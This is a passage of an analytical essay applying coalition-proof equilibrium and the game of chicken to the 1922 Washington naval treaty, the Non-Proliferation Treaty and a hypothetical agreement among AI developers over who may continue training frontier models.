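Even if no player would gain by leaving an arrangement alone, a group might gain by leaving it together. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, define two tests for whether an agreement is stable against groups. It passes the first, and is called a strong correlated equilibrium, if no group can switch to another plan that makes all its members better off while everybody outside the group keeps to the agreement. Few agreements pass. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, mutual defection fails because both players would gain by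 switching to mutual cooperation. Yet that switch is no real threat to the agreement, since each player would then defect again.

Their other test excludes plans that would break down in this way. A group's plan is self-enforcing if no smaller group within it, including a single member, has a self-enforcing plan of its own that makes its members better off still. An agreement is a coalition-proof correlated equilibrium if no group has a self-enforcing plan that makes all its members better off. The players may use random draws and private advice in their plans, but they must agree on the plans before the mediator gives its advice.

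In the five-player example, a group of only yielders cannot gain, because each yielder can get at most 6 points while A and B press on. If A joins some of the yielders but B stays out, A cannot gain, because it gets at most 10 while B presses on. A profitable plan therefore needs both A and B. The next table gives their payoffs if the others yield, with A's first.

| | B presses on | B yields |
| --- | --- | --- |
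| A presses on | 10, 10 | 13, 9 |
| A yields | 9, 13 | 10, 10 |

No cell gives both of them more than 10. Including yielders in the plan doesn't change this, because a player gets more than 10 only by pressing on alone. So no group can make all its members better off by switching to a definite outcome.

A and B could still toss a coin to decide which of them presses on alone. Each would expect 11 points, and C, D and E would get 9 each, so all five players would be better off on average. The designation is therefore not a strong correlated equilibrium. But the player that loses the toss would get 9 by yielding and 10 by pressing on, so the plan is not self-enforcing.

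To make the loser obey, A and B would need a system of private advice in which one of them was sometimes advised to yield when at least two others were pressing on. For example, A and B could each press on with C as often as alone. Between them, they get 22 points when one of them presses on alone and 16 when one presses on with C, compared with 20 under the designation. Every other way of making the loser obey also loses the pair more points than the coin toss gains them, so the designation is coalition-proof.

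A designation is less secure before the players know their roles. A public lottery over the ten pairs gives each player an average of 7.6 points, and the best private advice gives 8.54, so all five would want to replace the lottery before the draw. After the draw, A and B would refuse. In Moreno and Wooders's two-player example of chicken, private advice gives each player an average of 5. Before hearing that advice, both players would switch to different advice that gives an average of 5.25. If they can renegotiate only afterwards, a player told to press on already expects the highest payoff in the game and has no reason to agree.

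Some games have no coalition-proof agreement. In a three-player example that Moreno and Wooders discuss, the player with the lowest payoff under any agreement can find another player to join them in breaking it.

### What payments could buy

Payments between the players make more restraint possible. If B yields as well, B's payoff falls from 10 to 9, but each of the other four gains 3 points. Any one of them could pay B 2 points and still gain 1. But each would rather someone else paid, so paying B is itself a volunteer's dilemma.

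Compensating A for also yielding is harder, because A would lose 3 points while the other four would gain only one each. All four must contribute, since three of them could offer at most 3 points, which would just cover A's loss and leave them with no gain.

The payment arrangement also has to keep yielders from pressing on. When only A presses on, each yielder could gain 1 point by joining in, so each would have to put down a deposit of more than 1 point, which it would lose if it pressed on. For all five to yield, the deposits would have to be more than 3 points each. The group needs somebody to hold the deposits and judge who has pressed on. The smaller deposits can raise the group's total from 38 points to 49, and the larger ones would raise it only to 50.

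### When an outsider takes a place

A designation binds nobody outside the group. Suppose a sixth player, F, joins the game on the same terms and presses on regardless. If A and B also press on, all three get 5 points and the yielders get 1 each. Either A or B could get 6 by yielding instead, but each would rather the other did. If they have no rule for which of them yields, each presses on with probability 1/2, so all three players press on a quarter of the time.

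The group can avoid this by ranking its members in advance. If B ranks below A, B gives up its place to the newcomer. This settles the new roles without a fight, but it also makes entry safe for newcomers. F gets 10 points by pressing on, compared with 6 if it had joined as a yielder. Another outsider could then displace A in the same way.

If F expects A and B to stand firm, it does best to yield. But A, B and all the yielders lose 5 points each in every round that F tests them. A sanction could deter F, but if F expected B to make way, the sanction would have to exceed 4 points, the full value of the place. The group could also leave a place empty for an outsider. Only A would then press on at first, and the members would need a fine of more than 1 point to stop one another from taking the empty place.

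### Secret cheating

Under the basic designation, a player does not gain by cheating secretly. A player who challenges openly accepts 5 points instead of 6 in the hope that A or B will back down, but neither will back down in response to cheating it doesn't know about.

Secrecy becomes a problem when the group has agreed to extra restraint, because a player who is supposed to yield then gains by pressing on unnoticed. If inspectors catch only one cheat in five, the deposits must be five times as large: more than 5 points if the agreement lets one player press on, and more than 15 if it requires everyone to yield. No player earns 15 points in a round, so the stricter agreement may not be feasible without better inspection.

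Suspicion can also do harm when nobody is cheating, because A and B back down if they think each yielder is more than one-sixth likely to disobey. Suppose A puts that chance at 30%, and inspectors then visit each yielder. They catch 60% of cheats and never accuse an honest player. By A's estimate, a yielder has an 82% chance of passing, which is the 70% chance that it is honest plus the 12% chance that it cheats undetected. If it passes, A lowers the chance that it is cheating to 12/82, or about 15%, which is just below one-sixth. Imperfect inspection can therefore steady a designation, but the players must pay for it and reveal things they might prefer to hide.

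### When the old roles no longer fit

The pressing bonus was 4 points for everyone when the group chose the roles. A yielder whose bonus rises above 5 refuses to yield, as in the broken rotation. If A's bonus changes to *b*, A gets 6 + *b* by pressing on with B and 9 by yielding, so it yields if *b* is below 3. The designation holds as long as A's and B's bonuses are at least 3 and the yielders' are at most 5.

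The roles can look wrong well before any player would gain by departing from them alone. If A's bonus falls to 3.2 and C's rises to 4.8, still nobody would gain that way, but the group would earn 1.6 points more if A and C swapped roles. C might also reasonably ask why the weaker player still has the better role. Both would gain if C bought A's role for any price between 3.2 and 4.8 points. Where players can't trade roles, the group needs to review them regularly.

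A review reopens the dispute over who yields, and the players may spend resources beforehand to look strong. The outcome also depends on what happens if they fail to agree. If the old roles lapse and everyone randomises, a yielder expects 6.81 points instead of 6, so yielders have a reason to make the review fail. If the old roles continue, A and B have little reason to concede. Two arms control treaties illustrate these opposite rules.

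### Japan and the naval ratios

The naval treaty of 1922 gave its members unequal roles by limiting the total tonnage of their replacement battleships and battlecruisers. The limits were 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). The treaty was in force from August 1923 to December 1936, a little over 13 years.

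Japan's navy thought it needed at least 70% of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific, but the government accepted 60%. In return, Japan obtained a ban on new fortifications on many Pacific islands, according to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021). The ban made the lower ratio safer for Japan because the United States would find it harder to fight so far from home. Japan's prime minister also wanted arms control so that he could cut military budgets, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*.

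The United States also gave up the most tonnage. Its opening proposal was to scrap ships and building plans totalling 846,000 tons, compared with 583,000 for Britain and 449,000 for Japan (Arms Control Wonk, 2012).

Japan also expected to lose a race. Costlow's *Five Arms Control Lessons* (2022) quotes senior naval officials who considered 70% essential but advised accepting less, because Japan could not match American shipbuilding if the talks collapsed. They faced the same choice as C does when it is sure that A and B will press on.

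That belief weakened later. Congress was reluctant to pay for new warships in the 1920s and 1930s, and Costlow cites the naval historian John Mauer's view that slow American and British building tempted Japanese leaders to try to rival both fleets. This resembles the point at which C's doubt about A and B passes 1/4. Costlow, a former Pentagon official, is sceptical of arms control, so he may give this explanation too much weight. Japan's politics were also changing, and EBSCO's *Japan Renounces Disarmament Treaties* links the decision to leave to the condemnation that followed Japan's occupation of Manchuria in 1931.

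The ratio caused resentment from the start. Costlow describes a senior Japanese officer who wept and vowed revenge on the day his government accepted it. The limits also pushed competition into other kinds of ship. The treaty capped the size and guns of cruisers but not their number, and Japan built heavy cruisers as substitutes for battleships. By 1930, when the powers met in London to limit smaller ships as well, opponents within the Japanese navy had begun to challenge the treaty itself.

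Under the treaty, any member could ask for a review conference if changed circumstances affected its naval security, and all members were to meet after eight years to consider new technology. But amendments needed everyone's consent, and Japan no longer wanted a better ratio. *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, the note that accompanied Japan's notice, called for an end to the ratio system.

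Any one member could end the treaty for everyone by giving two years' notice. Japan asked the other powers to give notice jointly, and when they declined, it gave notice alone. The American Secretary of State, Hull (1934), expressed regret in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* but accepted that any nation may decline to renew a treaty, so the other powers had no breach to punish.

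### The five nuclear-weapon states

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has lasted much longer. It took effect in 1970 and now has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). Members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, unless they had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (treaty text in East Germany's law gazette, *Gesetzblatt der DDR*, 1969). Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met this condition.

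The qualifying date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature in 1968, so no state could rush to meet it. States that acquire nuclear weapons later cannot join the favoured group either. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. All four have nuclear weapons, but the treaty's members have never extended the favoured status to them. Doing so would have rewarded them for acquiring the weapons and encouraged other states to try the same.

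The other members have stayed in for several reasons. They have access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear-weapon states promise to pursue disarmament. Inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency and export controls, which doc.surf's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* describes, make secret programmes harder to run. Some members also have nuclear-armed allies that promise to defend them.

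The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is only partly a case of chicken. A country may want nuclear weapons more when a neighbour has them. If so, each yielder holds back partly because the others do, as in an assurance game, and inspections help by reassuring neighbours. The NPT's long life may therefore be weak evidence about the stability of designations in which each yielder would like to take any place that opened up.

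The members have found it harder to agree on how the favoured states should behave. In May 2026 their review conference ended without an agreed document, as the previous two had in 2015 and 2022. Most of the dispute concerned Iran. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the United States insisted on a statement that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear facilities under international inspection.

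Both complaints weaken the case for yielding. If a member can cheat, its neighbours are less safe than they thought, and if nuclear-armed states attack inspected facilities, accepting inspection looks less worthwhile. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure mainly to the Iran conflict, but describes it as part of a wider strain on the system.

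The favoured states also protected their position together. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states worked jointly to remove specific disarmament steps from the draft, even as they accused one another over arsenals and testing. They risked little by doing so because the treaty continues whether or not a review succeeds. The old roles remain in force until the next conference, due in 2031, and the other members' main grievance remains unresolved.

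The treaties probably lasted for different lengths of time partly because they had different rules on withdrawal. One dissatisfied power could end the naval limits for everyone, whereas North Korea's withdrawal left the NPT in force for the other members. But the treaties also differed in their weapons, their members and the politics of their time, so two cases can't isolate the effect of the withdrawal rules.

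### Would a designation of AI developers last?

It is uncertain whether AI developers are playing chicken. If they are, a designation would face all these threats much sooner than the treaties did.

Suppose two of five developers may continue. To keep yielding, each of the other three needs to believe that both are at least 75% likely to continue, assuming it trusts the other yielders. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their training within a few months of each other. If the two favoured developers seemed likely to pause after every accident, the others would have a reason to prepare to replace them. A substitute would have to start preparing before a pause, because training a strong model takes months, and much of that preparation would itself mean continuing development. The favoured developers' caution could therefore make the others less willing to hold back, unless the two announced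 their pauses early and the group had already named a substitute.

The favoured developers would also need to trust the yielders. A large data centre, like a battleship, is hard to hide, but outsiders can't easily tell what its chips are computing. Inspectors would need access to records of that work, and developers may resist this to protect trade secrets. Even good inspection would cover only what the rules defined as pressing on. Just as the naval powers turned to cruisers, a developer with a cap on its training runs could work on better algorithms or use more computing power when running its finished models.

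Payments to the developer that yields could make yielding more acceptable, though competition law may prevent them. The yielder might instead rent its idle chips to a developer that is continuing. The rent would compensate the yielder, but the extra chips would let the other developer move faster, so the danger could grow even if the number of developers continuing stayed the same.

Changes in strength are probably the greatest difficulty. The naval treaty took 18 months to come into force, as long as Gan's entire racing scenario. It then required two years' notice to end it, far longer than the few months that usually separate the leading American companies. If a yielder's bonus started at 4 points and rose by a quarter of a point each month, it would reach 5 after four months. Reviews would therefore be needed at least every four months, and each would reopen the question of who yields.

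A cut-off date would avoid repeated negotiations but work badly for AI. A state that could build a nuclear weapon in 1967 still has a powerful weapon today, whereas a developer that led the field a year ago may have fallen behind. A fixed date could reserve a place for a company that no longer needed it and hold back one that had overtaken the others. A formula could reassign the roles automatically, for example by making whoever is ahead wait, but developers would then have a reason to understate what their models can do.

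Developers outside the designation would add to the pressure on it. If only American companies took part, Chinese developers could still press on, and their models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. Once a Chinese developer became a serious competitor, an American company would have to yield to it, or more developers would press on than the designation allowed for. An American government is unlikely to order an American company to yield to a Chinese one.

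A designation that depended only on expectations would therefore probably last for months rather than years. It would be most likely to fail when a yielder or an outsider caught up with the developers allowed to continue. Inspections and sanctions could extend it, but only if they applied to developers outside the agreement as well as inside it.
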